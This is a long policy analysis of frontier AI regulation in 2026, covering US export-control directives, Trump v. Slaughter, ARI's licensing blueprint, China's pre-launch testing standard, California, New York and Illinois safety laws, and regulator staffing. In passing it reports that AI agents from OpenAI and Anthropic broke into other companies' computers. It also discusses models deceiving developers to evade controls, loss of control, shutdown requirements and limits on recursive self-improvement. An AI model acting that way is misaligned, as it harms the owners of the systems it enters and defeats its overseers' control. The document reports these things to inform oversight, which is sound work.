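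Without published criteria, a developer can't design a model to comply. It has to ask, and each release becomes a negotiation with officials who can change their minds. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the directive was part of that dispute. Outsiders can't test this without knowing the government's reasons.

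An appeal would have been difficult too. The main US export control statute exempts decisions under it from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a court might not have ruled within 19 days.

In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the EU's AI Office could end up demanding access that the US government forbids.

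### Could Congress make an AI regulator independent?

Critics of this arrangement might want to give the power to a commission whose members the president can't fire over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, while Anthropic's models were still offline, and the ruling makes such protection almost impossible for members of a body that enforces rules against companies.

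In March 2025, Trump fired the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter. By law, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that protection. The Supreme Court voted six to three to strike it down and overrule what remained of the precedent. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

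The Court identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, enforcing them through its own hearings and penalties, and suing companies in federal court. An AI regulator that set testing rules, fined developers and asked judges to block releases would have all three.

The ruling doesn't disturb the Federal Reserve, which has what the Court calls a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the first national banks. An AI regulator has no such tradition. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. The Court did not decide the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". It also said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with Congress's own functions.

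Congress could use that last exception to create a testing body that reports to it, with leaders the president can't fire, and leave orders and fines to an executive agency. The president could still ignore a report that a model was dangerous, but would have to do so in public if the body published its findings. It is uncertain whether such a body could force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, because the Court declined to define where executive power begins.

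Simply writing job protection into a new law could backfire. When the Court finds such a provision unconstitutional, it usually strikes down only that provision and leaves the rest of the statute in force. Congress could therefore try to create an independent AI commission and end up with an equally powerful one under the president's control. Congress should either give the regulator only powers it would trust any president to direct, or specify that some powers lapse if the job protection is struck down.

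The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other ways to limit a president's influence. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, require a supermajority for major decisions, or prescribe an agency's procedures. These rules might stop a president from using the regulator against a disfavoured company, but the first two would not stop a president from protecting a favoured one by firing a few commissioners and leaving their seats empty, so that the regulator could not act. Setting deadlines for decisions and letting outsiders sue when the regulator misses them would help more. In the dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked what the ruling means for civil servants. The answer matters for AI because an examiner who fears dismissal may be reluctant to report a danger.

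### What a federal law could look like

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed of the designs. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework in five areas:

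- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The rules would also apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

The blueprint keeps the power to stop a model quickly but adds most of what the June directive lacked.

| | Commerce's June directive | ARI's emergency order |
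|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | A new statute |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Senior officials in offices named by law |
| Evidence needed | Undisclosed | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| Duration | 18 days, until Commerce ended it | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| Court review | None automatic | Fast ruling on any extension, then normal appeals |

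The evidence requirement protects developers, but it could be too strict for the dangers that worry people most. A test might show that a model can help design a pathogen without showing that anyone is about to try. The NRC let the Davis-Besse plant keep running while it waited for similarly strong proof. For such cases, ARI offers a second route, in which each developer's framework would have to state when the company will stop. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they settled the dispute. A law would need to set a deadline for settling it, or an official could block a model indefinitely by continuing to object.

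ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers so that government staff can examine every developer from the start. Private verifiers would join later, if a good market for them emerges. When they join, each developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while government staff would still conduct a share of examinations. The regulator would pay the verifiers from a fund that developers pay into. This design applies the main lesson of the Gujarat experiment and would keep testing it. If the verifiers that developers chose regularly found fewer problems than the assigned ones, the regulator would know that letting developers choose was making verifiers lenient.

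The design also limits what a sympathetic administration could undo. The regulator could add areas of risk but not remove any of the original five, and a new standard could not protect the public less than the one it replaced. Congress would have to renew the whole system after nine years. But none of these rules would make an administration enforce the standards, and ARI would allow the Commerce Department to run the entire system.

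Bills in Congress range from narrow to very ambitious. Conner cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems. If a law lets a president temporarily restrict a model, Conner wants it to require disclosure, allow court review and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. In a letter, Senator Schiff's office (2026) similarly asks for a public framework in statute, so that companies and their customers can understand the rules.

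Senator John Thune has proposed a federal AI office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The choice between an office and a department would have little effect on independence, because the president could probably fire the head of either. The ban would require much better testing than ARI's blueprint does, because the department would have to prove what a model can do.

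### Why not leave things as they are?

Opponents of a new regulator argue that the government can already get what it needs through voluntary cooperation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and that other leading developers have agreed to do the same. It worries that a government able to hold back a model would use that power to obtain political concessions, for instance by asking why the model disagrees with federal policy.

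That worry is well founded, and *Slaughter* strengthens it, because any new regulator's leaders would answer directly to the president. But the administration stopped Anthropic without a new agency. To prevent this kind of pressure, Congress would have to restrict the export control powers that Commerce used, not just decline to create a regulator. Voluntary testing also still depends on developers' goodwill.

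A better argument against licensing is that a weak legal basis can itself be a safeguard, because officials who stretch export law risk losing in court and so may do it rarely. A statute that clearly allowed them to block models would make blocking normal and give courts less reason to intervene. The intelligence firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the recent restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. These are good reasons to keep the power narrow and short-lived, as ARI tries to do, but weaker reasons to keep the present system, in which the government blocks models anyway and doesn't have to explain why.

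### China's test before launch

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company can't lawfully offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people until it has completed a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The company assesses itself, then submits the results, its blocked keywords and its test questions to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can also test the model themselves before the national office decides on the filing.

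A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. It took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a 2024 technical document. Companies must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and check samples of their training data and the model's answers.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
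| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A company could pass the third check by making its model refuse everything, but it would then fail the fourth. A Western regulator could copy this pairing to discourage developers from passing a safety test with a useless model.

These pass thresholds would be far too lenient for catastrophic risks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or biased answers but not for working instructions to make a nerve agent. The company also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones, although the regulator's own tests reduce this problem.

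Much of China's testing is political. The standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The 2024 technical document urged companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of them.

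The system succeeds in getting companies to follow a standard. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, or about one a day between those dates. It publishes the list, and an app has to display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so customers and competitors can spot an app that has no filing number. By contrast, the US government treats even its list of trusted partners as secret.

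The known penalties have mostly fallen on small operators. In 2024, officials in Chongqing warned the company behind an AI writing website and made it suspend the writing function for 15 days. During a campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which had skipped the filing. The Interim Measures rely on other laws for fines, but a regulator that controls entry to the market needs fines less. In Becker's terms, a prominent company that launched without filing would almost certainly face a penalty, because the launch would be public.

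The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, but it binds companies in practice because the regulator uses it to decide who can launch. This suggests that a government could make an existing technical standard effective quite quickly by requiring developers to meet it before release, though developers would then have to follow any mistakes in the standard too. The Chinese requirement applies to public services, not to the underlying models. A company can use a model internally without filing it, and can publish a model's weights abroad after a test that never measured the model's ability to hack.

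China's experience also supports the James Madison Institute's fear that a government will use control over releases to control what models output. An American developer could challenge a political test under the First Amendment, while Chinese companies have no comparable protection. But the developer would have to know what the test was, which it might never learn under the current US framework.

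## State enforcement in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress considers a federal law, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. Each state requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that all three laws apply the framework requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with high levels of compute. State enforcement also has an advantage after *Slaughter* because the president can't fire state officials.

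California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Its enforcement design has changed repeatedly since 2024, and in late 2026 the state was moving back towards a bill its governor had vetoed.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The bill would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry and for experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons. State officials would have needed the board's approval before new regulations took effect, according to the bill's text on LegiPlex.

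SB 1047 also capped fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat at a percentage of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model: 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts Newsom had asked for advice, then proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would check what they say.

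Newsom signed the result, SB 53, in September 2025. It has no board, no mandatory audits and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the main objection in Newsom's veto message applies to it too.

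### Three offices share the work

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It didn't create a new regulator, but gave jobs to three existing offices, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists:

- The Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports from developers and the public.
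- The Attorney General can sue developers that break the law, for up to $1 million per violation.
- The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report on its abilities and limitations and the results of their risk assessments. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that this report must disclose whether any outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

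SB 53's main achievement is to legally require large developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks, which they could previously abandon whenever they liked. But the law doesn't assign any office to check whether they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

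SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments reduced the number who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking, which may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

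The fines alone are too small to deter a large developer. The Attorney General would have to win the maximum fine 250 times to cancel out the hypothetical developer's gain from skipping a test. A lawsuit could still hurt the company by making its internal documents public.

### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows how a loosely written framework can protect the company that wrote it.

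California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in in July didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report the break-in to the state.

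Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. According to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026), he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, so the Attorney General can investigate incidents that developers have no duty to report. The state must still learn of those incidents first, and in this case OpenAI had already disclosed the incident publicly. Bonta had not announced a fine under SB 53 by early December.

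In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Since OpenAI had already disclosed its own incident, a wider reporting duty would probably add little to its burden and would also bind its competitors. That is a reason to read the company's proposals carefully, but not to reject them.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends that states and the EU require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. This protection would address a problem with SB 53, under which the office receiving a report belongs to the same state that might sue over it.

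LaRoche points out that the state laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer has to keep. Adding to the list of reportable incidents wouldn't fix this. An AI agent can take thousands of actions in a few hours, and a company that deletes its logs after a week may have no evidence left by the time a 15-day report arrives. Requiring developers to preserve those logs would cost little compared with training a model, and it would make the Attorney General's subpoenas much more useful.

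### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on external oversight of AI companies. SB 813 creates an official designation for organisations that are good at assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory registry for auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for an "independent verification organization". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company, university, nonprofit or individual apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for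 reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This could help because a competitor's engineer knows which tests are easy to game. But all the companies benefit from tests that are cheap to pass, so the agency shouldn't treat agreement among their engineers as proof that a test is good.

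An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final version left the commission out.

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and unregistered auditors can't sell or carry out these audits from then on. The public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

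Both laws allow the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the company chose and paid its auditor. SB 813 requires market-rate fees that don't depend on the result, but an auditor could still expect to lose a client after a critical report. AB 1405 bans audits by anyone with a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and forbids auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts also required auditors to wait 12 months between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Dropping that rule makes qualified auditors easier to find, but lets an auditor hope for a job offer as soon as the audit ends.

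Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This could encourage careful developers to pay for audits, but it also creates demand for lenient auditors, much as bank rules created demand for lenient credit ratings. The agency could counter this by having someone recheck a sample of audits, which neither law requires.

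The scheme may also be difficult to fund. The agency estimated that the 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 audit firms covered that through registration fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could keep small nonprofits out. The state will probably have to subsidise the registry or charge developers.

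An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California's deadlines fall after 2027, although Newsom has told the agency to hurry.

### Back towards SB 1047

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to growing public alarm after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The agencies had to consider placing external evaluators at AI companies, verifying safety frameworks independently, requiring a "kill switch", and adding loss-of-control incidents to those that developers must report.

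The recommendations came out on 18 November. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the regulatory markets proposal. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
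- require developers to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

None of this is law, and a governor can't impose most of it alone.

| California measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
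| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None |
| SB 53 | Law, in force | Must publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents |
| SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | May hire a designated assessor |
| AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 2029 | Auditors must register; no duty to hire one |
| September executive order | In force | None; it instructs state agencies |
| November recommendations | Proposals | Would add standards, testing, shutdown orders and a cap on self-improvement |

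A shutdown power would be the biggest change, because under SB 53 the state can only impose a modest fine or do nothing. It would work only on models whose weights the developer hasn't published. California courts can give orders to a company based in California even if the servers are in another state. The power could be as arbitrary as the Commerce Department's action in June unless it had limits like those on ARI's proposed emergency order.

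The cap on self-improvement would be harder to enforce. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so inspectors would have to decide when this help becomes one model designing another. If the legal test were whether a human took part, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. A limit on the computing power a company gives to automated research would be easier to check, but inspectors would need access to the company's internal records.

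Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects praise from researchers and safety groups, but it draws on Newsom's press releases and quotes no critics, so it does not indicate how developers or legislators will react. One supporter described the plan as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the official summary proposes only a power to cap it.

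On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that California lawmakers wanted to station independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models. These auditors would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but those inspectors work for the government, and auditors hired by the developers would be less independent.

### New York and Illinois

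New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same basic plan as SB 53, but each adds something California lacks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days; 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 72 hours | Required |
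| Independent audit | Voluntary | Not required | Required every year |

New York adds a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Charges to large developers pay for the office. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are no stronger a deterrent than California's, but New York will have staff whose job is to read what developers submit. Placing the office in a department that also oversees other industries is a common precaution against regulatory capture.

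Illinois's annual audit is the closest any state has come to verification. The lessons from Gujarat about assigning auditors and rechecking their work apply here. The audits could also benefit people in other states, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, and an auditor hired for Illinois may find problems that affect all the model's users.

### Choices that the statutes leave open

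*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. It argues that acting too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. It identifies three decisions that will shape how well the law works: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports.

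The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded startup with a powerful model and few customers. Under SB 53, such a company has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish a framework. A threshold based on training spending as well as revenue would close this gap.

Some dangerous models fall below every threshold. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite the worm as a reason to extend independent incident reporting to open models and AI agents. Reports from users and security researchers would be more practical here than duties on developers, because the person running a freely available model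 may be unknown.

The level of detail in a framework determines whether anyone can enforce it. The Attorney General will struggle to prove that a developer broke a promise to "assess cyber risks appropriately", but can easily prove a breach if the developer promised to run three named tests and delay release when the model passes any of them. SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises, so a cautious lawyer will advise them to make vague ones. The state can fix this only by setting minimum contents for frameworks itself, as the November recommendations propose.

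Sorting incidents will get harder if lawmakers also require reports of near misses, because a small office could receive far more reports than it can investigate. Ranking reports only by the harm done would place a minor injury above a case where an AI agent got into a hospital's network and happened to do nothing. The office should also consider how bad the incident could have been and whether the same failure could happen at another company.

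Several of the report's contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to implement the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of the expert group behind "trust but verify", is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. The job changes show how few people write these policies and how easily those people move between the state and the companies it oversees. The changes aren't evidence that the report favours industry, because all three worked on it before moving.

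*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes a similar view of transparency, calling it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also prefers disclosure to approval before release, because it leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. The summer's break-ins weakened that argument. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence for later laws, but the most important evidence of 2026 came from voluntary disclosures of incidents that it didn't cover.

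### A patchwork, or a national standard?

Opponents of state regulation argue that AI companies operate nationally and shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. They also object that one large state can in effect decide policy for the whole country. Congress considered a ban on state AI regulation in 2025 as part of President Trump's spending package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

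So far, the state requirements are fairly uniform. The three laws use the same revenue threshold and require similar documents, and CSIS finds the same emphasis on safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer can write one framework for all three laws and meet their separate reporting rules by following the shortest deadline. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable, and SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal law. Compliance costs are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

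The objection would become much stronger if states adopted the November recommendations separately. A developer can send three reports, but it can't follow two contradictory testing standards or keep a model running for one state while another orders a complete shutdown. A state could also shut down a model that hospitals in other states rely on, even though it isn't accountable to their patients. For standards and shutdown orders, one capable federal regulator would be better than several state ones.

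No federal regulator for frontier AI exists yet, and overriding state laws before creating one would remove the only general US statutes that make frontier developers follow their safety frameworks. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. Developers would probably prefer a federal law that sets a maximum. If Congress made SB 53's requirements the maximum, Illinois's audits would end and no office in the country would be responsible for checking that developers comply. A fairer bargain would override state rules only on subjects where a federal regulator already has the powers and staff to enforce its own rules.

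## How many people an AI regulator needs, and whether it can hire them

A legal power to test models is only useful if the regulator employs people who can run the tests. Public bodies with such staff have dozens of them, about a hundred at most, and pay them much less than developers do. The number a regulator needs depends mainly on how often developers release models and how thoroughly the regulator tests each one.

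### What the headcounts count

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the whole office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, but they worked in six units, including one called "AI for Societal Good".

Three days after Stan's article, McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they are in addition to the 36, the total is 74, still fewer than the 100 that a German draft law proposed for Germany's national authority alone. But the 36 and the 38 might be different counts of much the same team. In September, eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, and AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) still put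 the existing team at 36.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which does not enforce any rules, has roughly 100 employees in total and £360 million of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. The US equivalent, CAISI, will receive only about $10 million this year. If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, the money would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

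The table includes METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models, for comparison. The pay ranges come from *Regulating AI Agents* and leave out company shares.

| Employer | Staff | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 125 in total; 36 in the evaluation unit | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 100 | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 30 | $200,000–340,000 |
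| Leading AI companies, European offices | Not comparable | $241,000–422,000; some above $724,000 |

### Six kinds of work

A headcount also hides what people can do. An AI regulator needs at least six kinds of staff:

- Model evaluators try to get a model to do something dangerous. Some of them have to know biology or chemistry as well as machine learning.
- Security engineers build closed environments for the tests and check whether a developer could stop a spy from stealing its model.
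- Investigators read logs, interview employees and work out what a company knew and when.
- Lawyers write demands for information and defend the regulator's orders in court.
- Incident analysts sort the reports that come in and look for the same failure at several companies.
- Staff with security clearances handle results that could help an attacker, and deal with intelligence agencies.

The last group overlaps with the others, because an evaluator who finds a new way to make a pathogen needs a clearance too. Otherwise, people in one group can't easily do the work of another. A regulator that loses its only biologist can't replace that person with a lawyer, even though the headcount would stay the same.

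### A workload estimate

The following estimate uses invented figures to show how the workload adds up. Suppose five developers each make four releases a quarter, and testing each release takes six people four weeks. The number of full-time evaluators is then

developers × releases × people × weeks ÷ weeks in a quarter = 5 × 4 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 40

That is 480 person-weeks of testing, before any investigation or court case. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

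| Assumption | Person-weeks per quarter | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 480 | 40 |
| Eight developers | 768 | 64 |
| Two releases per developer | 240 | 20 |
| Twelve people per release | 960 | 80 |
| Two weeks per release | 240 | 20 |
| Ten working weeks in the quarter, after leave and training | 480 | 48 |
| Full test for one release in four; two people for one week on the others | 150 | 13 |

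The last row saves the most staff time, because many releases are small updates and testing them all in full would waste scarce staff. But Boeing's change to MCAS also looked small to many people at the FAA, so the regulator, not the developer, should decide which releases get the short check.

Forty evaluators would also be too few about half the time, because releases don't arrive evenly. In the starting case, an average of 6.7 releases are being tested at any moment, and 40 people make up six full teams. If release dates are independent, the number being tested follows a Poisson distribution and exceeds six about 50 percent of the time. Eleven teams, or 66 people, would be enough 96 percent of the time. But developers watch their competitors and often release models close together, so the peaks could be higher. A regulator with the power to delay releases could let models queue instead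 of hiring for the peaks, but then developers would blame its staffing for every week they lost.

Other work needs staff too. If the Commission opens its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and each occupies eight people, they will need 16. If checking each reply to its August requests takes one person two weeks, 30 replies would occupy five people for a quarter. With 66 evaluators and perhaps ten security engineers, the total is 97. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. It is partly luck that 97 is so close to 100, since halving the number of releases alone would cut the total by dozens. Even so, it's hard to find plausible assumptions under which 36 people could test every significant release and also run two large investigations.

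### Hundreds of auditors in other industries

We can also estimate how many people an AI regulator needs by looking at how other dangerous industries organise their audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published in the proceedings of the AIES conference on AI and ethics, compared nine cases, most of them American. The cases included aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, large online platforms and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

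The researchers scored each case on features such as the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information and market concentration. Some measures were crude, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern and specialists' salaries to measure how rare the necessary skills were. The researchers then compared the scores with how much of the auditing a public body did itself.

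Public bodies did more of the auditing in high-risk fields dominated by a few companies, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where a mistake does less harm and there are too many products or firms for an agency to check each one.

From this, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for deciding who should do an audit:

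1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If the risk is severe or poorly understood, the auditor has to be independent of the company.
2. Ask who has the necessary skills, staff and access, or could build them efficiently.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For frontier AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that examine a model's internals or concern national security. They argue that public staff don't depend on the developer for repeat business and can get security clearances, and that there are few enough developers for an agency to keep up. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management procedures, much of its security, and its scores on standard benchmarks.

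To estimate staffing, they scaled the number of public staff in each case to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. If AI remains as risky and concentrated as they assume, a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. They also expect a model or security audit to need up to 12 people per threat. With separate teams of 12 for four threats, the formula above gives 48 people per release and 320 evaluators overall.

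Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. An industry that doubles its revenue without adding developers doesn't have twice as many models to test. A bigger problem is that the study describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether it works. It counts aviation as a case of high public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. The study is better evidence that governments usually build large teams for this kind of risk than that a particular number of people would be enough.

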